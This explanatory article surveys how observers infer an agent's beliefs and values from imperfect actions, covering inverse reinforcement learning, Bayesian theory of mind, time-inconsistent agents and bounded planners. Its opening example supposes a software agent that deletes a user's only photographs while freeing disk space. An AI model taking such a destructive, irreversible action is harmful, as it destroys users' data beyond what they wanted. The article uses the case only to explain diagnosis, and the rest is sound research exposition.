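# Separating an agent's beliefs from its values by watching imperfect behaviour

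## What does it mean to infer beliefs and values from actions?

Inferring beliefs and values from behaviour means using what an agent does to work out what it thinks is true and what it is trying to bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Psychologists study how people make such inferences about one another, economists make them to recover consumers' preferences, and machine learning researchers make them so that a system can pursue the same goals as a human demonstrator. The task is hardest when the agent acts badly, because the action alone does not show whether the agent wants the wrong thing, believes something false or has planned poorly.

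Suppose a software agent is told to clear space on a user's disk. It finds a large folder and deletes it. The folder held the user's only photographs, and there was no backup. Assume that the agent values freeing the space at 1 and leaving the folder alone at 0, and that destroying an only copy subtracts L. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to a backup existing. The expected value of deleting is then 1 − (1 − q)L. An observer who sees the deletion can interpret it in at least three ways.

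The agent may have been ignorant. With q = 0.95 and L = 10, it cared a lot about the photographs but was nearly sure there was a backup, so deleting looked worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. It may have been indifferent. With q = 0 and L = 0.5, it knew this was the only copy but cared less about losing the photographs than about gaining the space, which again makes deleting worth 0.5. Or it may have been short-sighted. With q = 0 and L = 10, deleting is worth −9 by the agent's own values, but it counted only the space gained and never worked out the loss.

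The difference matters because each fault has a different remedy. The ignorant agent needs information. Once it is told that no backup exists, the value of deleting drops from 0.5 to −9. Telling the indifferent agent changes nothing, because it already knew, and it will keep deleting until someone changes its training or its values so that L rises above 1. The short-sighted agent has the right facts and acceptable values but needs to think further ahead, perhaps under a rule that it must trace the consequences of a deletion before carrying it out. If an operator mistakes indifference for ignorance and gives the agent a reliable index of backups, the agent will still delete files that have no backup.

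"Ignorance" here means false or missing beliefs that lead an agent with acceptable values to act badly. "Misaligned values" are values that would lead an agent to harm what people want even if all its beliefs were true. The indifferent agent has misaligned values but no malice. It would slightly prefer the photographs to survive, but it values the disk space more.

### Policies, planners and Markov decision processes

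To treat the problem exactly, researchers need a model of how beliefs and values turn into actions. The model represents the agent's values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome (economists call this utility). It represents the agent's behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including the agent's beliefs, its biases and the limits on its thinking. Each action an observer sees, such as a deletion, is a single draw from the policy. An observer who watched forever would know the policy perfectly but would still have to infer the reward function and the planner.

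The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice. It consists of states the world can be in, actions open to the agent, rewards, and transition probabilities, or dynamics, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) illustrate the model with golf in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the dynamics describe where the ball might land, and every stroke has a reward of −1.

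The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward, p gives the transition probabilities, and V(s′) is the best the agent can expect from the next state s′ onwards. The sum runs over all possible next states. In the folder example, deleting gives an immediate reward of 1. The agent believes there is a probability of 1 − q that deleting leads to a state in which the user looks for the photographs and finds nothing, which is worth −L. With γ set to 1, this gives the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − q)L.

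The three readings now have places in the equation. Ignorance is an error in p: the agent puts the chance of disaster at 5% when it is 100%. Indifference lies in the reward, since the bad state is worth only −0.5 to the agent. Short-sightedness is a failure to compute V(s′) at all. (A very low γ could also produce the deletion, but for a different reason. An agent like that may foresee the loss perfectly well and simply not care about anything that comes later, which makes it a matter of values.)

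Real agents do not always take the best action, so the model needs some room for error. The standard device is softmax choice, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected value):

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost never errs. At β = 2, the ignorant agent and the indifferent agent both delete the folder with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or about 73%, because deleting is worth 0.5 to each of them. Once someone tells the ignorant agent the truth about the backup, its probability of deleting falls to about 1 in 65 million.

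Economists arrived at this formula by another road. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, trace it to Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 on single choices and Rust's extension of 1987 to choices over time. In the economic version the agent makes no mistakes. It responds to private considerations that the observer cannot see, and if those follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), its choices look from outside exactly like softmax noise. So the randomness that β describes may be the agent's error or the observer's missing information, and the formula is the same for both. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, which is γ here.)

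### Running the planner backwards

A planner takes a goal and returns actions. An observer wants the reverse, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, give the idea in one line:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how plausible the goal was before the agent did anything. The middle term is the probability that an agent planning for that goal would act as this one did, calculated using softmax choice. The observer does this for every candidate goal, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and repeats the process after each new action.

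Even good planning does not reveal an agent's values if different values would call for the same actions. Chandra and colleagues demonstrate this with a cartoon kitchen, borrowed from earlier work by Ullman and others, in which a strong robot and a weak animate cube of cheese each want to sit on one of two coloured tiles. The robot may want to help the cheese, hinder it, or do neither. When the program computed and animated the best behaviour for a helpful robot, the robot walked to its own tile while the cheese reached the other one unaided. The observer model inferred which tile each character wanted, but not whether the robot was helpful, because an indifferent robot would have done much the same. In another animation the robot also planned well, but its path to its tile blocked the cheese, and a viewer could not tell whether it meant to obstruct the cheese or was indifferent to it.

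This way of reasoning has two names, with partly separate histories. In machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward that the designer supplies, while IRL starts from behaviour and recovers the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in some domain. They also identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy then does equally well. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives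 by as much as possible.

The assumption of optimal behaviour fits human data poorly. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) drops it. In its model, the probability of a path grows exponentially with the path's total reward, so equally good paths are equally likely and worse ones are less likely but still possible. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments, and inferred the weight drivers implicitly gave to turns and to different types of road. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

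Their model applies the exponential rule to whole paths, while the softmax formula above applies it to single actions, and the two can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. The path version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the second, so the route with its own first turn gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If drivers actually spread evenly over the three routes, an observer using the action version would wrongly infer that they prefer some routes to others.

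Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning and use it to explain how people interpret each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum sketched the approach in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). For the 2009 paper, they showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. They compared the answers with those of a program that combined softmax planning with Bayes' rule. In some mazes the wall had a gap. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, both people and the program rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely. The best version of the program, in which the dot could occasionally change its goal, gave answers that correlated with people's at 0.97.

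That number slightly overstates the evidence for the theory. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96 on the same task, because in most of the mazes the latest move is enough to identify the goal. The stronger evidence comes from the trials in which the latest move fit two goals equally well and only the earlier path distinguished them. In those trials people used the earlier path, as inverse planning predicts, which the crude rule could not do.

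Baker and colleagues treat "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) as labels for the same kind of idea, and the mathematics supports this. The two differ mostly in purpose. IRL researchers usually want a reward function they can train a machine on, while cognitive scientists want to match human judgements, including the mistaken ones. Cognitive scientists have also been quicker to extend the method beyond goals. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, describe a body of work that reasons from actions back to goals, utilities or beliefs about the world.

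### One action, three unknowns

How an agent acts depends on what the agent believes, what it values and how it plans, so inferring any one of these from its actions requires assumptions about the other two.

A game from Ying and colleagues shows how inferring someone's goal depends on what they believe. Alice is on an obstacle course with a gold, a silver and a bronze trophy, and the bronze one is behind a red door. She picks up a red key. If keys open doors of their own colour, she is probably after the bronze. If keys open only doors of a different colour, a red key won't help her reach the bronze, so she must want one of the others. The rule that matters is the one Alice believes. If she has it backwards, an observer who assumes she knows the real rule will confidently name the wrong trophy.

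The founding studies dealt with this by fixing the beliefs in advance. Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot could see the whole maze, so its beliefs matched its surroundings, and left the inference of beliefs to later work. Ziebart and colleagues treated the road network as known. In their results, a cabbie who took a longer road because of a false rumour that a bridge had closed would appear to prefer that road. Economists call their version of the assumption rational expectations, which means that the agent's subjective probabilities equal the true ones.

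It is also possible to assume an agent's values and infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and others (2025) on professional tennis players, which assumes that a server gains 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of the serves reveals what the players believe about their chances with each kind of serve. Rawat and Rust show that, in general, a policy alone does not determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together, so inferring them requires assumptions or information from outside the policy.

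The deleted folder shows how much can turn on what the observer brings. Suppose the observer starts out 90% confident that the agent is careful (L = 10), leaves 10% for indifference (L = 0.5), and then sees the folder go. If the observer also assumes q = 0.95 and β = 2, a careful agent would delete with probability 0.73 and an indifferent one with probability 0.88. Weighted by the starting confidence, that is 0.66 against 0.09, and the agent is still probably careful. Other assumptions give other verdicts on the same deletion:

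| Assumed belief in a backup | Assumed reliability | Probability that the agent is careful |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95 | β = 2 | 88% |
| q = 0 | β = 2 | about 1 in 5 million |
| q = 0 | β = 0.1 | 84% |

The bottom row lets the agent have good values by assuming that it chooses almost at random. This represents poor planning badly, because a low β makes an agent erratic everywhere, while the short-sighted agent fails in one predictable way. But an observer can explain the same behaviour by either noise or motive, as the maze experiments showed. When Baker and colleagues allowed the dot only a single fixed goal, their program could explain detours only as errors, and it matched people's answers best at β = 0.5. When they allowed the dot to change goals, the best value rose to 2. The movements were the same in both cases, but the program could now explain detours as changes of goal.

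## How can an observer infer beliefs and values at the same time?

Harold leaves his dormitory on a Sunday morning, walks to the campus library and finds the door locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library opens on Sundays. But he might be almost certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that a small chance justifies the walk. Or he might know it is closed and only want to return a book through the night drop box. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) use this example in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* to show that inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other, because the less Harold expected the library to be open, the more he must have wanted the book. Desperation is also a better explanation for a visit at midnight on Saturday than for one at noon on Tuesday.

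The early studies of inverse planning avoided this trade-off by assuming that the agent's beliefs were correct. Bayesian theory of mind drops the assumption and applies the same method to combinations of a belief and a set of desires. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the everyday ability to explain people by what they think and want, and "desires" is their word for values.)

### Planning with a blocked view

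The standard example is a hungry student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck serve his campus, but it has only two parking spots for them, so at least one truck is always missing. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

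Baker and colleagues model this student with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent plans from a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Here the distribution covers what might be in the far spot: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent the student, because its agent knows the state of the world.

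The observer begins with a prior over the student's initial belief and his desires. In the 2011 model, the value of each truck to him can range from −20 to 100 in steps of 20, which gives 343 possible sets of desires. The observer pairs each set with a range of initial beliefs, and all the pairs start out about equally likely.

Next the observer works out what the student can see from each place he stands, and how that changes his mind:

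b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

Here y is a possible arrangement of trucks, x_t is the student's position at time t, o_t is what lies in his line of sight, and b_t(y) is the probability he gives to y. Until he rounds the building, his view is equally compatible with all three possibilities for the far spot, so his belief stays where it was. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, his probability for the Mexican one drops to almost nothing. (It doesn't reach zero because the model includes a small chance of overlooking something in plain view.)

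The observer next models how the student plans. Each step subtracts 1 from the student's total reward, and eating at a truck adds whatever that truck is worth to him. The best plan depends on how a sure meal nearby compares with the chance of a better one out of sight. There is no need to add a separate desire for information, because looking behind the building has value whenever what he might find there would change where he eats. The observer allows for error by assuming the student picks actions by softmax, with the value of each action calculated from his belief instead of from the true state.

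Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, combine these pieces with Bayes' rule. For a single action a, in a situation s that the observer knows, their formula comes to

P(b₀, b₁, o, r | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, r) × P(b₁ | b₀, o) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, r)

The terms, from right to left, are the prior over the initial belief b₀ and the desires r, the probability that the student sees o, the change of his belief from b₀ to b₁, and the probability that someone with belief b₁ and desires r would take action a. The result is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of belief and desires.

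### Why turning back reveals so much

People who watch the student conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also conclude that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

A simplified calculation shows where this conclusion comes from. Let u_K, u_L and u_M be what the three trucks are worth to the student, and let p_L and p_M be his initial probabilities that the Lebanese or the Mexican truck is in the far spot. Suppose that going to look adds c steps to his walk, and that from the corner the two spots are equally far away. Looking is then worthwhile if

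p_M × max(u_M − u_K, 0) + p_L × max(u_L − u_K, 0) > c

When he passes the Korean truck, the observer learns only that he hopes for something better. When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, the observer learns that u_L is below u_K, so the second term is zero and the hope of Lebanese food cannot have motivated the walk. What remains is

p_M × (u_M − u_K) > c

So he must prefer Mexican food to Korean, and he must have thought there was a real chance that the Mexican truck was there. If c is 10 steps and he was 0.8 confident that the truck was there, it must be worth at least 12.5 steps more to him than the Korean one. If he was only 0.2 confident, the difference must be at least 50 steps. A longer detour raises c and strengthens the conclusion, and in the 2011 experiment people's ratings did depend on how far the student had to walk to see the hidden spot.

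Other paths reveal less. If the student goes straight to the Korean truck, he probably likes it best of what he expects to find, but almost any belief about the far spot would be consistent with that choice. If he walks round and finds the far spot empty, his path doesn't show whether he was hoping for Lebanese or Mexican food. The turn at the corner is more informative because the observer knows what the student has just learned and can compare his behaviour before and after.

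### How closely the model matches people

To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people from the MIT subject pool animations of the student. The 78 scenarios varied his starting point, his route, the shape of the buildings and the number of trucks on campus. The participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set off. In the 2011 analysis, which used the 54 scenarios where he finished his lunch trip, the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a simpler model in which he always knew where every truck was, and 0.61 and 0.39 for a model in which he never updated his belief.

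The 2017 paper compares the full model with three alternatives on 73 scenarios:

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A rule that uses only his movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

These figures probably come from a reanalysis of the first paper's ratings, not a replication. Both papers describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants, six women and eleven men, and both exclude one man who misunderstood the instructions. The second paper also leaves out five scenarios in which the student took a needlessly long route. No combination of belief and desires makes that route sensible, and those scenarios had produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011.

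The movement rule in the last row of the table challenges the theory, because it predicts people's belief ratings as well as the full model does without representing a mind at all. Its ten weights, fitted to the ratings, link movement towards a spot with liking a truck or believing it is there. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule's predictions fall into two clumps with little variation inside them, and that it does worst of all on desires. The full model's 0.91 for desires also needs careful interpretation. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and returns", and after accounting for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios have almost no further relation to people's desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The model gets the seven types right, which is impressive because nobody tuned it to each type,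 but this is weaker evidence than 73 independent successes would be.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The 176 participants, recruited online, knew that the agent preferred food cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. They could not see the carts and had to infer their locations from the agent's path. In one scenario, the agent looks north, goes west to look there, then returns north to eat. Most people concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west and C was in the east. The agent would have left B only to look for A, and if it had found C in the west, it would have gone on to the east. So A must be in the west and closed. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the alternatives, even though the movement rule had 48 fitted weights this time.

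In the first experiment, both people and the model inferred desires more consistently than beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, reaching for a glass shows what a person wants more directly than any movement shows what she believes is in it. Infants can infer goals at five months, but children don't robustly understand false beliefs until about four years old.

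Agreement with human judges does not prove that an inference is correct, though, because the animated student has no real beliefs to check it against. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) used simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and preferences were known. The pedestrians move among 24 places, all of them open, but each pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,040 walks labelled with the true preferences and beliefs, then tested whether it could recover both from paths alone. It recovered preferences fairly well, but its F1 score for false beliefs, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of false beliefs it catches, was only 33%.

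In that world, the sign of a false belief is that a pedestrian doesn't go somewhere, but a pedestrian who never visits a café may think it is closed or may dislike it. The network's main clue is that someone who used to go there stops going. Part of the low score comes from the training, which also rewarded the network for predicting destinations; the score had peaked at 40% before falling. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief component entirely, the network's accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of what it had been. So a system can predict where an agent will go without inferring much about what the agent believes.

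### Agents who give in to temptation

The student in the food-truck model may be ignorant but otherwise plans well, apart from random slips. People also make systematic errors. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and an observer who expects near-optimal choices will conclude that this person values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended the method to agents who may have false beliefs and may also be inconsistent over time.

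The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting. The agent multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the discount. With k = 1 and time measured in days, it prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values them at about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100. The discount factor γ in an ordinary Markov decision process never causes such a reversal, because it reduces value by the same proportion for every step of delay.

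How the agent acts depends on whether it foresees the reversal. A naive agent assumes that it will always rank the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts the change and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small town that has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The naive agent sets out for the café by the shortest path, but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. The sophisticated agent has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

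Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five things:

θ = (p, U, Y, k, β)

Here p is the agent's prior belief about the state of the world and U is its utility function. Y is its type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), k is the strength of its discounting, and β is the reliability of its choices, as before. (Evans and colleagues write α for β.) When the agent knows the state, it chooses by softmax:

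P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The delay d is 0 for the choice the agent is making now and rises by 1 for each step it imagines ahead. The last term averages over the next state s′ and over a′, the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as though its future self will discount rewards as it does now. The sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, which is the delay it will have when it makes that choice. Naivety is therefore a sort of ignorance, since the naive agent is wrong about what it will do. If the agent is unsure of the state, it also averages over its belief about the state, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it sees more.

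The observer uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the agent's path, with flat priors within limits. If the path ends at the doughnuts, the observer concludes that the agent is either naive or very noisy. If the agent is naive, the observer can also infer a good deal about its values. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, the café is worth V, k = 1, and walking is free. From the start, the nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 6. The agent sets out for the café instead of the nearer doughnuts only if V/7 exceeds 10/4, so V must be above 17.5. After 3 steps, it reaches a turning that is 1 step from the other doughnut shop and 3 from the café. It chooses the doughnuts there only if V/4 is less than 10/2, so V must be below 20.

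Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing the two routes to 120 participants. The participants knew that the agent had accurate knowledge, and they had already seen it go to the café twice. They rated four explanations for each route from 1 to 3. They rated temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. Explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk scored lower.

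### The closed noodle shop

Suppose the observer doesn't know what the agent knows. The longer route to the café also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. An agent takes that route and ends up at the café. It may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or, if β is low, it may have wandered. It may also have wanted noodles, falsely believed that the shop was open, and settled for the café when it found the shop closed.

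The posterior links the agent's belief to its taste for noodles. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, it must like noodles a lot, or it would not have gone that way. If it thought the shop was closed, its taste for noodles could be anything, because noodles played no part in the choice. An observer therefore cannot learn from an agent's behaviour how much it wants something it believes it cannot get.

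In a second experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the naive route and 40 to explain the sophisticated one, in their own words and with no information about the agent's past choices or knowledge. Some mentioned temptation ("The temptation was too much to fight", one wrote of the doughnuts), but false beliefs and simple preferences were more common explanations for both routes. On the naive route, for example, the agent might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop, or might have preferred the one further away.

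The model ranked temptation below those two explanations as well, probably for the same reason as in the doughnut example. There, temptation explains the naive route only if V is between 17.5 and 20, and an observer with a flat prior over V gives that range little probability. Ignorance of the nearer shop explains the route for a much wider range of values. Evans and colleagues give the same reason for their result. People had favoured temptation in the first experiment, but its instructions had ruled out false beliefs and the earlier trips had shown a liking for the café.

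### Choosing the preferred option less often

Allowing for bias can reverse an inference about preferences. Evans and colleagues constructed three episodes in which the same agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. An observer using a model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, since a preference for the café plus a weakness for doughnuts accounts for all three trips. That probability is higher if the observer initially considers very noisy choices unlikely.

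It is still not much better than a coin toss, and the human result is just as close to one. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 percentage points. If each person gave one answer, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of about 14 points. So the experiment does not establish that most people see a preference for the café. It suggests that they aren't just counting meals, since nearly everyone should have said doughnuts if they were.

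Here, "prefers" refers to the agent's preference before discounting, which Evans and colleagues treat as its real one. The same three episodes could also be explained by saying that the agent wants the café when it is far from the doughnuts and wants doughnuts when it is near them.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give an example with higher stakes for the agent's reputation in slides for a talk on *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. You promise to comment on a friend's paper. Doing the work lowers your utility by 1, once, and each day afterwards raises it by R because you have helped your friend. Each day you leave the promise unkept lowers it by a tiny amount. You promise on the first of eight days and then do nothing for the remaining seven. A consistent agent would do the work if R were more than about 1/6, so an observer who assumes consistency infers that you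 care very little about your friend and has to explain your promise as noise. An observer who allows for naive discounting infers a higher R, because you may have put the work off each day while still meaning to do it.

Delay alone may not show this. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies an agent who decides each period whether to complete a task before a deadline, when the net benefit of doing it varies at random. The agent uses quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is similar to hyperbolic discounting but applies one extra discount to everything later than now. Heidhues and Strack prove that the agent's chance of finishing, if it has not finished already, rises towards the deadline. They also prove the converse, that for any data with this pattern and any degree of impatience, some distribution of benefits fits the data, whether the agent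 is sophisticated or fully naive. Someone who files a tax return in the last week may be weak-willed, or may have been waiting for a day when the job was less tedious, and an observer could not tell which from any number of such returns. Evans and colleagues can infer more because they use their agents' routes as well as their timing, and because their priors limit what the utilities can be.

### Ridges instead of peaks

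The joint posterior is a surface over two axes, the strength of a belief and the strength of a desire, with height showing probability. If the behaviour were enough to identify both strengths, the surface would have a single peak. Very often it has a ridge instead, a line of belief-desire pairs that explain the behaviour about equally well.

Three students with different beliefs and tastes can behave identically when deciding whether to walk round the building. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the Mexican truck is there and values it at 100 more than the Korean truck. Another says 40% and 50, and a third says 80% and 25. Each has an expected gain of 20 from looking, minus 10 for the walk. A single softmax choice with β = 0.2 then gives each an 88% probability of going to look. Each turns back if he finds the Lebanese truck and likes it less than the Korean one. If they did this every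 morning and their beliefs about the odds never changed, an observer still couldn't tell them apart after a year.

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in experiments on human movement. Someone who keeps throwing a ball short of the target may expect targets to be closer than they are, or may dislike the effort of a long throw. The method uses a neural network to speed up the calculation, so a researcher can draw 20,000 samples from the posterior in about ten seconds and see whether one explanation stands out or many combinations of beliefs and values fit about equally well.

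Reporting average beliefs and values can hide a ridge. Averaging the first and third students gives a 50% belief and an extra value of 62.5, but a student with those averages would go to look about 99% of the time, which none of the real students do. Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with this kind of average, taken separately for beliefs and desires. Their results therefore show that people's typical answers are close to the model's, but not whether people understand the trade-off between beliefs and desires.

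The student's position along the ridge also determines whether he was ignorant. If the Mexican truck comes one day in five, a student who gave it an 80% chance was badly mistaken, and a timetable would have saved him the walk. A student who gave it a 20% chance knew the odds and wanted the food enough to walk anyway, so he would make the same choice with a timetable.

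## How can limited planning be told apart from false beliefs and unusual goals?

In the model of the hungry student, any departure from his best route is a random slip. The agent that deleted the photographs without tracing the consequences made a systematic error. A planner that looks only three steps ahead, for example, always misses what happens on the fourth.

Softmax choice cannot represent limited planning, because the probability it gives to an action depends on the action's true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of a maze-solving agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away, but finding the route takes more searching, and the agent settles for blue. An observer who assumes softmax choice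 has to predict the same behaviour in both mazes, so the change looks like a weak preference or erratic choice. If the agent can't search that far, a hint about the first turn would be enough to send it to the orange star.

### Acting on a partial plan

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the agent's planner as limited. The agent plans a little way ahead, acts on that partial plan, and replans when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

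Each time it plans, the agent draws a search budget, which is the number of states it will examine. After each state it carries on with probability q, and it stops searching the r-th time it fails to carry on. With r = 2, the average budget is 38 states when q = 0.95 and 8 states when q = 0.8.

The agent spends the budget on a noisy version of A\* search, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough guess of the remaining distance to the goal g, h(s, g). It then picks a state with probability

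P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / T)

where T sets how random the search is. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write γ, which is the discount factor here.) If two states have estimated totals of 10 and 11, the agent is about 7 times as likely to examine the better one when T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when T = 0.1. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it picked.

The randomness is in the agent's planning, and the agent follows each plan exactly. A short stretch of behaviour is therefore very informative, because few combinations of goal and plan would produce that exact sequence of moves.

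The observer uses a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every new observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis. When a hypothetical plan runs out, the observer extends it by running the agent's planner a little further. It can also drop hypotheses that have lost nearly all their weight and copy those with high weights. Because the observer only plans as far as the agent has acted, it never has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal.

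### Recognising a goal from a failed plan

One of the test environments is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works once. In one episode the agent wants the blue gem, which requires two more keys from the bottom of the maze. It picks up the nearest key, walks past the door to the red gem and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue one. This wastes the key, and the agent can never reach the gem. The observer is unsure at first which of the three gems the agent wants, drops red when the agent passes the red gem's door, and settles on blue when the agent unlocks the door on the way to the blue gem.

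A simplified calculation shows why softmax choice gets this sort of case wrong. Suppose a yellow gem lies in the open, any gem is worth 100 and each step subtracts 1. Unlocking the door is a pointless four-step detour for an agent that wants yellow, but it forfeits 100 for an agent that wants blue. At β = 1, the agent that wants yellow makes the detour about 2% of the time, while the agent that wants blue practically never unlocks the door, so an observer who sees the door unlocked becomes almost certain that the agent wants yellow. Suppose instead that the agent's search has a 60% chance of stopping before it reveals the second door. An agent that wants blue then unlocks the first door about 60% of the time. An observer who starts from even odds between blue and yellow is now 97% sure of blue, and has also learned that the agent's search was short.

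Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two observers that assume softmax choice. The first computes the best policy for each goal by sampling states from the whole environment. The second is given all the test routes in advance, which would be impossible in live use, so it can concentrate on the states that matter. The table gives the share of problems in which each observer ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through the episode, and the average computing time per step.

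| Task (number of possible goals) | Limited-search observer | Softmax observer | Softmax observer shown the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91%, 4 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2 s |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

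The ordinary softmax observer does no better than chance on the gems and the servers because its calculation never finished properly, so its low scores aren't evidence against softmax choice as a theory of behaviour. The second, better-informed softmax observer is a better test of the theory, and by this stage it is ahead on all four tasks. The clearest advantages of limited search are its speed in large environments and its early accuracy in the gem maze, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the episode, compared with 44% for the second softmax observer.

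The test also favoured the method, because the imperfect routes came from the same planning model that the observer assumed. On routes from five human volunteers, the method still picked the right gem 79% of the time and the right word 73% of the time.

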